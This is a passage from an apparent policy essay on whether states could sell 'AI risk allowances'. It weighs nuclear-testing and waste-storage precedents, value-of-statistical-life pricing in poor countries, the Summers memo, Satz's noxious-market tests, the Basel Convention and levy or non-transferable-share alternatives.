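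Some Marshall Islanders argued in court that their government had no authority to settle their claims. The U.S. Department of Justice (1988) opposed them, and two federal appeals courts held that the agreement barred their suits. One was the Federal Circuit, which adopted the reasoning in *Juda*. The people of Bikini dropped their own appeal after Congress voted $90 million over five years for their resettlement fund. The payment depended partly on their ending the case (Nies 1988, *Bikini v. United States*). By holding out, they gained more than the $75 million their government had negotiated for them, although the new money was for resettlement.

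After the Tribunal's awards went unpaid, the people of Bikini and Enewetak sued again. Rader (2009) wrote for the Federal Circuit that the two governments had clearly agreed to end the courts' jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. The settlement does let the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more if new damage makes the original terms "manifestly inadequate", but Congress need not agree. The country asked in 2000 and did not get what it requested.

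The two countries renewed the Compact in 2023. The American negotiator, Joseph Yun, acknowledged that language about the nuclear tests had helped break a deadlock, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023). The United States still maintains that the original agreement settled everything.

The case shows that a government can sign away its citizens' claims over their objections and that courts may enforce the deal. It doesn't show that a government may license a new danger, since the tests had ended 25 years before the negotiators signed. Settling old claims and licensing new danger do overlap a little here, because the settlement covered illnesses that nobody had yet diagnosed. A state that sold an AI risk allowance and also promised not to sue the buyer would combine a licence with a settlement, leaving its citizens without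 protection from the risk or a legal remedy for the harm.

Treaties should avoid fixing compensation in advance. The Marshallese fund paid what the negotiators had agreed, but the damage was many times greater. A treaty could instead make the buyer's payment to survivors depend on the actual damage, though that helps only if there are survivors. The Marshallese won more money than the original agreement gave them because they were alive to sue, petition and renegotiate for decades.

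### British nuclear tests in Australia

Australia's agreement with Britain did permit future danger. In September 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked whether Britain could test an atomic bomb on islands off Western Australia. His Australian counterpart, Robert Menzies, agreed in principle within days, without consulting his cabinet. The public learned of the plan in early 1952. Between 1952 and 1957 Britain exploded twelve nuclear weapons, three in the Monte Bello Islands and nine in the South Australian desert, at Emu Field and Maralinga. Smaller experiments, some of which scattered plutonium, continued until 1963.

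Britain paid no fee for the permission. Menzies wanted a close alliance, and some Australian officials hoped for access to nuclear technology. The tests mainly endangered servicemen, site workers and Aboriginal people whose land lay in or near the test areas. In 1957 soldiers found an Aboriginal family camped beside a bomb crater at Maralinga. Nobody had asked such families for consent, and most Aboriginal Australians could not then vote in federal elections.

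A Royal Commission led by the judge James McClelland investigated the tests in 1984 and 1985. It found that Britain had fired the first bomb at Emu Field in winds that would produce unacceptable fallout, without considering the people living downwind. It said that officials' attempts to keep Aboriginal people safe during the 1956 tests at Maralinga showed "ignorance, incompetence and cynicism". It recommended that Britain pay to clean up the sites and that Australia compensate the Aboriginal owners. Britain eventually contributed £20 million, less than half the cost of the clean-up, and Australia paid the Maralinga Tjarutja people A$13.5 million.

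Australia had also released Britain from most of its liability in 1968, relying on a British survey that badly understated how much plutonium remained. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on waivers, a material error about the facts can invalidate a waiver, particularly if the responsible state misrepresented those facts. Australia therefore had at least an argument for reopening the matter, but the two governments settled it by negotiation, so no court ruled on it.

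A sale of AI risk could easily repeat both mistakes. One leader might approve it as a favour to an ally before anyone else has examined the danger, and the seller might have to rely on the buyer's account of its project. A treaty could require a parliamentary vote before any sale and give independent inspectors access to the developer's tests. Either would have helped in 1950, when Menzies had no debate or independent estimate of the fallout.

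Menzies worked in Canberra, more than a thousand kilometres from the bomb tests at Maralinga, and could be fairly sure that they would not hurt him. A prime minister who sold extinction risk, by contrast, would share the danger, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or pay for a clean-up.

Australia's consent to one country's nuclear tests did not oblige it to accept another's, and in 1973 it took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from French tests in the Pacific. Likewise, a state that had sold its own AI risk allowance could still object to a developer that had no allowance.

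### Spent nuclear fuel at Skull Valley

The Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a Native American tribe with about 120 members, came closest to selling exposure to a future danger. Its reservation lies in the Utah desert, about 70 kilometres from Salt Lake City. In the late 1990s the tribe's chairman, Leon Bear, signed a lease with Private Fuel Storage, a group of electricity companies. The companies wanted to store up to 40,000 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel on the reservation in steel and concrete casks for as long as 40 years. The price was confidential, but the press estimated it at tens of millions of dollars.

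Supporters said the tribe needed the income and already lived near hazards for which it received no money, including an army site for testing chemical and biological weapons. Opponents, including Margene Bullcreek, who lived on the reservation, saw the waste as a threat to their land and way of life. They disputed whether the members had properly approved the lease, and some accused the leaders of favouring their own supporters when sharing out early payments. Rival groups also fought over who legally led the tribe.

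Most of the people the project could have harmed were outside the tribe. The Salt Lake City area had about a million inhabitants, who had no vote in the tribe and received none of the rent. Utah passed laws to block the project, but the federal courts struck them down because nuclear safety was a federal matter.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the chance that an air force jet, flying over the valley on its way to a training range, would crash into the casks. The Commission's limit was a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that released radiation. In 2003 its licensing board estimated the chance of a crash at just over four in a million and refused to approve the site. The companies then showed that most crashes would not break open a cask, which brought the estimate below the limit, and the Commission granted a licence in 2006.

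The lease also needed approval from the US Department of the Interior, which acts as trustee for tribal land. The Department refused later that year, concluding that a prudent trustee would not approve it. One concern was that the waste might never leave, since the government had not opened a permanent disposal site. A federal judge set the refusal aside in 2010 and told the Department to reconsider, but the companies never built the storage site.

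Several features of the case would recur in a sale of AI risk. A small community would have received all the rent for a danger it shared with a much larger population, and its members could not agree on who was entitled to sign. The trustee could override the tribe's consent, which protected opponents within the tribe but denied its leaders the power to make their own bargain. States have no such trustee, so a treaty would have to create one for an outside body to review each sale.

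The nuclear estimate was also much firmer than any estimate for AI would be. The Commission could count flights, study crash records and calculate how hard a jet would hit a cask. Even so, its experts took years to decide whether the danger exceeded the limit.

As with the Swiss waste site, storing the fuel in Utah would have removed it from other places. The companies could have moved the casks if they began to leak, and even a bad accident would have left most of the country unharmed and able to help, but neither remedy would be possible after human extinction. A treaty could copy the timing of the Skull Valley project, which gave the tribe's members, the state of Utah, the regulator and the trustee years to argue about the danger before the first cask was due to arrive.

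## Sales by poor states, and compensation or prohibition as alternatives

The Skull Valley tribe signed its lease partly because it needed the income. Poor states would be the most likely sellers of AI risk allowances for the same reason, and they would probably accept much less than the $10 billion in the earlier example.

### How poverty sets the price

The minimum price depends on the value of a statistical life, the amount regulators assign to preventing one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, that value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure, which is typical of American regulation, to the danger from AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year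 of US GDP per person.

The state in the earlier example sells a risk of one in 80,000. At $10 million a life, that risk is worth $125 to each citizen, or $12.5 billion to all 100 million. The earlier price of $10 billion assumed $8 million a life. Both values of a life suit a rich country. The value is lower in a poor country because people there have less money to spend on safety.

Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, estimated the value for 182 countries by scaling an American figure to local incomes. Their formula is V = V₀ × (I/I₀)ᴱ, where V₀ is the American value ($13.4 million), I₀ is American income per head ($85,980), I is income per head in the other country, and E measures how strongly the value depends on income. If E is 1, halving income halves the value. They also tried an E of 1.5 for low-income countries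 and 1.2 for middle-income ones, which makes the value fall faster than income. Multiplying their results by one in 80,000 gives the lowest payment that citizens should accept for the risk:

| Income group | Value of a statistical life (E = 1) | Payment per person | Payment to a state of 100 million | Payment per person with the higher E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.36 million | $4.50 | $450 million | $0.75 |
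| Lower-middle | $1.55 million | $19 | $1.9 billion | $13 |
| Upper-middle | $3.82 million | $48 | $4.8 billion | $37 |
| High | $10.29 million | $129 | $12.9 billion | $129 |

These are international dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poor countries, so a buyer paying in ordinary dollars would need even fewer. Other estimates are lower. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives Tanzania a value of about $240,000, or $127,000 with an E of 1.5, which would make the payment $3.00 or $1.59. Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) puts the average for low-income countries at $107,000 and the value for Burundi at $45,000, which would make the payment $1.34 or 56 cents.

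Most of these numbers are extrapolations from rich countries, because researchers have rarely asked poor people directly. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya whose consumption averaged $329 a year. Their answers implied a value of a statistical life between $66,795 and $90,453, or about a dollar for the risk in the example. The researchers think this is higher than extrapolation would predict for people so poor.

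Surveys of this type ask what people would pay to be safer, so the answers are limited by how much money people have. A seller must instead decide how much to accept for being less safe, and people usually name a higher figure when they are giving something up. But Redfern and colleagues also asked participants to act as policymakers choosing between programmes that save lives and programmes that hand out cash. The results were similar even though participants were no longer limited by their own budgets. Some of the gap between rich and poor countries may therefore reflect how much good a little money does for very poor people.

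The figures in the table are minimum prices, and the actual price would depend on how many allowances buyers wanted. Nearly half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so if states divided the allowances by population, nearly half the allowances would have a minimum price below $20 a head. Buyers who needed no more than that number could make poor sellers compete on price, and a rich country that wanted $129 a head would sell nothing.

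### The World Bank memo

The best-known argument for sending pollution to poor countries is in *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers 1991), which suggested that the World Bank should encourage dirty industries to move there. Summers was then the Bank's chief economist. According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), a younger economist, Lant Pritchett, had written the passage as an ironic aside in a seven-page critique of a draft report. Pritchett says someone later cut the memo to one page, which made it look like a policy proposal, and it reached the press in that form. Summers took responsibility and later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

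Whatever its author intended, the argument deserves an answer, because similar reasoning would favour buying AI risk allowances from the poorest sellers:

1. The cost of harmful pollution is the earnings that people lose through illness and death.
2. Earnings are lowest in the countries with the lowest wages.
3. Therefore a given amount of pollution costs least in those countries.
4. Moving pollution there saves a rich country more than it costs the poor one.
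5. The rich country can share the saving, so both countries gain.
6. The World Bank should encourage changes from which everyone gains.

Steps 1 to 3 are in the memo, and the others make its conclusion explicit. Summers gave two further reasons. First, the initial units of pollution probably do the least damage, so a country with clean air can take more with little harm. Second, people care more about clean surroundings as they get richer. Where a fifth of children die before age five, few people will worry about a one-in-a-million change in the chance of prostate cancer.

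*Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers* (Hausman and McPherson 2010) treats the memo's argument as an instance of standard welfare economics, which makes it harder to dismiss as one official's lapse. Because it is welfare economics, the argument rests on moral premises as well as facts. In *Economic Analysis, Moral Philosophy, and Public Policy*, Hausman and McPherson criticise economists for equating people's welfare with getting what they prefer, and they deny that welfare is the only thing that matters. Someone who accepted every fact in the memo could therefore still reject step 6.

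Hausman and McPherson's most specific objection is to step 5. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hausman and McPherson call applying this test to whole countries a "cheat", because a country can gain while the people living beside the dump lose. Everyone in the selling state would bear the extinction risk equally, but they might not share the money equally. If ministers kept the $450 million, the national accounts would show a gain even though nearly every citizen would be worse off.

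For AI, the argument already fails at step 4, because selling an allowance, unlike exporting waste, does not move the danger away from anyone. If an American developer bought an unused share from a low-income state for $450 million, the project would cause 4,250 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. At Jones's $10 million a life, those deaths would cost Americans alone $42.5 billion. Pega and colleagues calculate a worldwide average value of $3.76 million a life, so the 100,000 expected deaths across the world would cost $376 billion. The seller's poverty lowers the price of the allowance but not the damage. By the memo's own reasoning, the project should go ahead only if its benefits exceed $376 billion.

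Summers remarked that opponents could use moral objections to exporting pollution against every World Bank proposal for freer trade. That reply doesn't answer the objection to selling exposure to AI risk, which is an ordinary economic one about harm to people outside the deal.

The memo's point about child mortality is more persuasive. A one-in-80,000 risk is far smaller than the dangers that poor families already face. If health programmes could save a life for every $5,000, the $450 million would save 90,000 people, 72 times the expected deaths in the selling state. But that is fewer than the 100,000 expected deaths worldwide, so the sale would narrowly fail Locke's test, which includes deaths among foreigners.

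### Satz's four tests

Satz (2010), in *Noxious Markets*, proposes four tests to distinguish the markets that people find abhorrent, such as those in bonded labour or toxic waste, from ordinary ones. Two concern the people trading: whether they have weak agency, meaning that they lack information or somebody else trades for them, and whether one side is so vulnerable that it will accept almost any terms. The other two are whether the market does extreme harm to individuals and whether it does extreme harm to society. Doing badly enough on any one test can make a market noxious.

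A sale of exposure to AI risk would usually involve weak agency, because the buyer would know far more about its project than the seller and a government would be trading for its citizens. In *I am Debra Satz, co-host of the 'Philosophy Talk' radio show*, Satz mentions dictators who run up debts on behalf of their populations, and a dictator could sell exposure to AI risk in the same way. Satz adds that poor information is most damaging when a long time passes between a deal and its consequences, as it would with a ten-year allowance.

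The selling states would also often be vulnerable. A government that can't pay its nurses may accept an offer that no government with a decent alternative would consider. Satz counts this as a problem even when the sale leaves the poorer party better off, because the buyer profits from the seller's desperation.

The test of extreme harm to individuals is harder to apply. Death is an extreme harm, but the citizens of the selling state would very probably be unharmed, whereas anyone who sells a kidney is certain to lose it. Satz gives no rule for unlikely disasters and says her tests have no numerical thresholds. If only the size of the worst outcome counts, the sale fails the test badly. If probability also counts, a single sale might pass, but the whole market would be much harder to defend.

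Satz finds it difficult to show that trade in toxic waste harms society in her sense, by undermining people's standing as equals. Her example of the *Titanic* suggests that extinction risk might do even less of this harm. Some of the ship's passengers had bought tickets that didn't guarantee them a place in a lifeboat. Satz quotes the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, who points out that a captain who was sure of a place might steer a riskier course. This worry doesn't apply to extinction, because AI developers would die too. In a lesser catastrophe, however, rich people might have private shelters and stores of food, and the worry would apply.

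But an AI risk market resembles another trade that Satz wants to ban, the sale of votes. An allowance a state leaves unused works like a vote against taking more risk. If rich developers bought the unused allowances of poor countries, they would also be buying those countries' say in how much danger the world accepts. Satz (2023) argues in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* that people who sell their votes are selling something they do not fully own as individuals. A state's share of the world's permitted risk is similar, since using it affects everybody. This seems the strongest reason to think the market would harm society even if every seller got a good price.

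Satz wants the remedy for a noxious market to address what is wrong with it, for example better information where agency is weak and higher incomes where people are vulnerable. She does not conclude that governments should ban every such market, since a ban can drive the trade underground and leaves the sellers as poor as before.

### What the Basel Convention does

Governments have tried two remedies for the trade in toxic waste. The Basel Convention, a treaty adopted in 1989, requires prior informed consent. The exporting country must describe the shipment of hazardous waste in writing to the importing country and any country on the route, and the shipment may not begin until they agree in writing. The exporting country must also block the shipment if there is reason to believe that the importer will not manage the waste safely. If the deal can't be completed as agreed and no other safe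 arrangement is possible, the exporting country must take the waste back.

Many poor countries thought the Basel Convention's consent requirement was too weak, since a desperate or corrupt government could agree to take the waste. In 1995 the parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which came into force in 2019. It bars members of the OECD and the European Union, along with Liechtenstein, from exporting hazardous waste to any country outside that group, even for recycling and even if the importer agrees. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, and the United States has not ratified even the original Convention.

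Prior informed consent would be a useful minimum for AI risk allowances. A buyer would have to describe its project before a government could sell, and the selling state could demand its allowance back if the buyer broke the terms. Like the Convention, this rule would protect governments from being misled, but it would not show that citizens had agreed.

Copying the Ban Amendment would be more awkward because China is not a member of the OECD. Chinese developers could buy allowances from Nigeria while American developers could not. A treaty would need to forbid purchases by any country with frontier AI projects. Even then, it would protect poor countries less than a ban on waste exports does, because an AI project in Germany could kill people in Ghana whether or not Ghana had sold it an allowance.

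### The double bind

People in poor countries are already exposed to the risk from frontier AI. Nobody asked them before developers began building it, and Christoph notes that most countries have no practical leverage over it. If the global risk were one in 1,000 per decade, a person whose statistical life is valued at $360,000 would bear a risk worth $360 per decade without compensation. For a country of 100 million people, that comes to $36 billion. A tradable allowance would give these countries something that developers need. Banning them from selling it could leave them exposed to the same risk without payment.

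In *Market-Inalienability*, Radin (1987) argues that anything important to personhood, such as bodily integrity, should not be for sale in an ideal world, and that even talking about it as tradable degrades it. But she accepts that a ban may be unjustifiable in a world of unequal power, and that allowing a limited trade may sometimes be better. She calls this dilemma the double bind. Permitting the sale lets poor people trade away something that nobody should have to sell, while forbidding it takes away money they need and does nothing about their poverty.

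Applied to AI, the argument against a ban is:

1. If one poor state refuses to sell, the buyer will get an allowance from another.
2. Therefore a ban on the sale would not make the poor state's citizens safer.
3. The ban would deprive them of the payment.
4. Therefore the ban would make them worse off, by their own standards as well as an economist's.

Rippon (2014), in *Imposing options on people in poverty*, answers a similar defence of markets in human organs by arguing that the option to sell can itself be a harm. *I don't care too much for money, money can't buy me lungs* (2010) illustrates the point with a tenant who can't pay the rent. The tenant can sell some possessions or find more work, but doesn't have to consider selling a kidney. Once organs can be sold, the tenant has to consider it, and other people may begin to expect it.

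A government that asked for debt relief while holding an allowance worth $450 million could expect its lenders to demand that it sell. If it couldn't legally sell, the lenders would have no reason to ask. This pressure is a drawback of allowing sales, but it has to be weighed against the benefits of having an asset to sell, and most indebted governments would probably be glad to have one.

Step 1 has a more serious problem. The step may be true for any one state, but mainly because the other states can sell. Suppose again that only the United States and China run frontier projects and that they hold about a fifth of the allowances. Without trade, they use 16 of the 80 shares and the other 64 stay idle. Each idle share that a state sells exposes a citizen of a low-income country to added risk valued at $4.50, so a government that gets $5 a head for its own share appears to make a small profit.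 If all 64 holders reason this way and sell, the added risk to that citizen is valued at 64 × $4.50 = $288, but she has received only $5.

A ban that covered every seller could therefore make poor people better off by their own standards. Satz makes a similar point about child labour. One poor family may gain by sending its children to work, but when most families do so, adult wages fall until hardly any poor family can afford to keep its children from working, an option that a ban restores.

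The calculation assumes that the leading powers would accept the same cap without trade, but they might insist on a looser one. It also leaves out the benefits AI could bring to poor countries. If the additional projects brought the average citizen more than $288 in cheaper medicine and higher income, she would have reason to welcome them even without payment. And a ban would achieve nothing if the two leading powers already had enough allowances for every project they wanted. But where trade would bring many idle allowances into use, the double bind is a weaker objection to a general ban than to a ban on one country.

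### Consent, compensation or no transfer

There are alternatives to a market and a ban. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, set out a general scheme for comparing ways to protect an entitlement, which is a legal right to have or do something. *Who Owns What?* uses the example of a polluter and a resident to explain the two decisions the law must make. It must first decide whether the resident is entitled to clean air or the polluter is entitled to pollute, and then choose how to protect that entitlement.

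Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking but must pay a sum that a court or other authority sets. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes this as compelling the transfer and paying damages. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder can't transfer the entitlement at all. Krawiec (2009) distinguishes inalienability from a rule that lets people give something away but not sell it, which is the rule many countries apply to kidneys.

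For AI risk, a property rule is the market in allowances. A liability rule would be a levy that developers paid to everyone they endangered, at a rate fixed by treaty. Inalienability would give each state a share that it could use or leave idle but never transfer. (Allowing gifts would not work, because a developer's government could "give" aid in return.)

| Objection | Market | Levy | Non-transferable shares |
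|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people accept too little | Remains | Met if everyone gets the same rate | Met, since nobody sells |
| People outside the selling state get nothing | Remains | Met | Remains, but they face less danger |
| Citizens have not agreed to the danger | Met in part, for sellers | Remains | Remains for the shares in use |
| Human lives should not have a price | Remains | Remains | Met |
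| Poor states bear the danger unpaid | Met for sellers | Met | Remains |
| Each sale harms the other sellers' citizens | Remains | Met if the rate covers the full danger | Met |

The levy does well in the table only if its rate is very high. The OECD notes that a single value of a statistical life may be appropriate for policies that affect several countries, and its world average is $2.7 million. At that value, each person would receive $33.75 for a one-in-80,000 risk, and the developer would owe $270 billion. If the developer could pay no more than the $10 billion from the earlier example, each person would receive $1.25. The levy would therefore either stop the project or pay people a small fraction of the $33.75.

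Stopping the project might be right, since a developer whose expected profits can't cover the cost of the danger may be doing more harm than good. But some projects, such as a cure for a common disease, could be worth far more to the public than the developer could charge. A levy would stop those too unless governments paid part of it.

A liability rule is most useful when bargaining is impractical, as it would be with eight billion people. Courts usually set damages after the harm, when they can see how bad it was, but a levy on extinction risk would have to pay people in advance, based on an estimate. If the true risk were ten times the estimate, everyone would have received a tenth of what they should have. The levy would also take away the right to refuse, which many people would want to have.

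Governments could instead spend the levy on making AI safer. Jones ends by asking whether they should tax the chips used for AI and fund safety research with the revenue. In his main calculation, the risk of extinction is 1 percent and research could remove at most half of it. Even without counting the welfare of future generations, it is then worth spending 15.8 percent of national income a year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of income. The best level was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or research did little to reduce it.

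Rich and poor people might disagree about spending the money on research. Suppose that the levy could either give everyone $33.75 or fund research that reduces the world risk by a tenth, from 0.001 to 0.0009. The reduction is worth $1,000 to someone whose statistical life is valued at $10 million, far more than the cash. It is worth only $36 to someone whose statistical life is valued at $360,000, and at the lower estimates for poor countries the cash is clearly better. A treaty under which all the money went to research would therefore match the preferences of rich countries, though it would also protect children and later generations, who have no say in either choice.

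Non-transferable shares are the simplest of the three arrangements and the only one that doesn't put a price on danger to life. Their weakness is the double bind. A treaty could reduce it by adding a levy, charging the leading powers for the shares they use and paying the money to everyone else.

### Whether safeguards would repair a sale

Radin remarks that limited trade may be better than none, which suggests keeping the market but restricting it. A price floor would address the sellers' poverty most directly. If no state could sell for less than $33.75 a head, the low-income state in the example would receive about $3.4 billion instead of $450 million. Desperate sellers could try to undercut the floor with secret concessions, such as cheap mining rights for the buyer's government. A higher price would also make the sale more tempting to a corrupt ruler. And if 64 states sold at the floor,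 the added danger to each poor citizen would still be valued at $288, more than eight times what she received.

A referendum would help with weak agency. Redfern and colleagues found that people in poor, rural parts of Ghana and Kenya could make complicated choices about small risks after careful training with pictures and practice questions, so voters with little schooling may be able to judge a risk of one in 80,000 if they are trained similarly. Training every voter would be expensive, but a government could instead train a few thousand randomly chosen citizens and publish their conclusions before the vote. A referendum would not reduce vulnerability, though, because a hungry voter has the same reasons to accept a bad offer as a bankrupt government does. It also gives no say to people in other countries.

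Short-term allowances would let a seller change its mind. A one-year allowance would carry a risk of about one in 800,000, worth 45 cents to a citizen of a low-income country, and the government could refuse to renew it if the developer had a bad safety record. This would work for a danger that ended with the allowance, but a developer that trained a dangerous system in the first year would still have it in the second. The treaty would therefore have to make the developer shut the system down or keep buying allowances for it. A government that relied on the income might also renew every year without much scrutiny.

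Of these safeguards, only approval by the other exposed states addresses the danger to people outside the selling state. Requiring every state to agree would bring back the holdout problem. A two-thirds majority would be more practical, but buyers might then pay for votes, and poor states would be selling their approval instead of their allowances.

The states without frontier AI projects might do better if they agreed to sell their 64 shares only through a joint authority, which would divide the proceeds equally among their 6.4 billion people. Because the authority would answer to all these states, it would have to count the danger that each sale posed to all of them. One share means 80,000 expected deaths in those countries, so at the OECD's world average value per life, the authority should ask for at least $216 billion, whereas a low-income state selling alone might accept $450 million.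 Developers would probably buy very few shares at the authority's price. They would also have a strong incentive to tempt individual members to leave, and a government with a debt payment due might agree, so the treaty would have to bar registration of any allowance that a member sold on its own.
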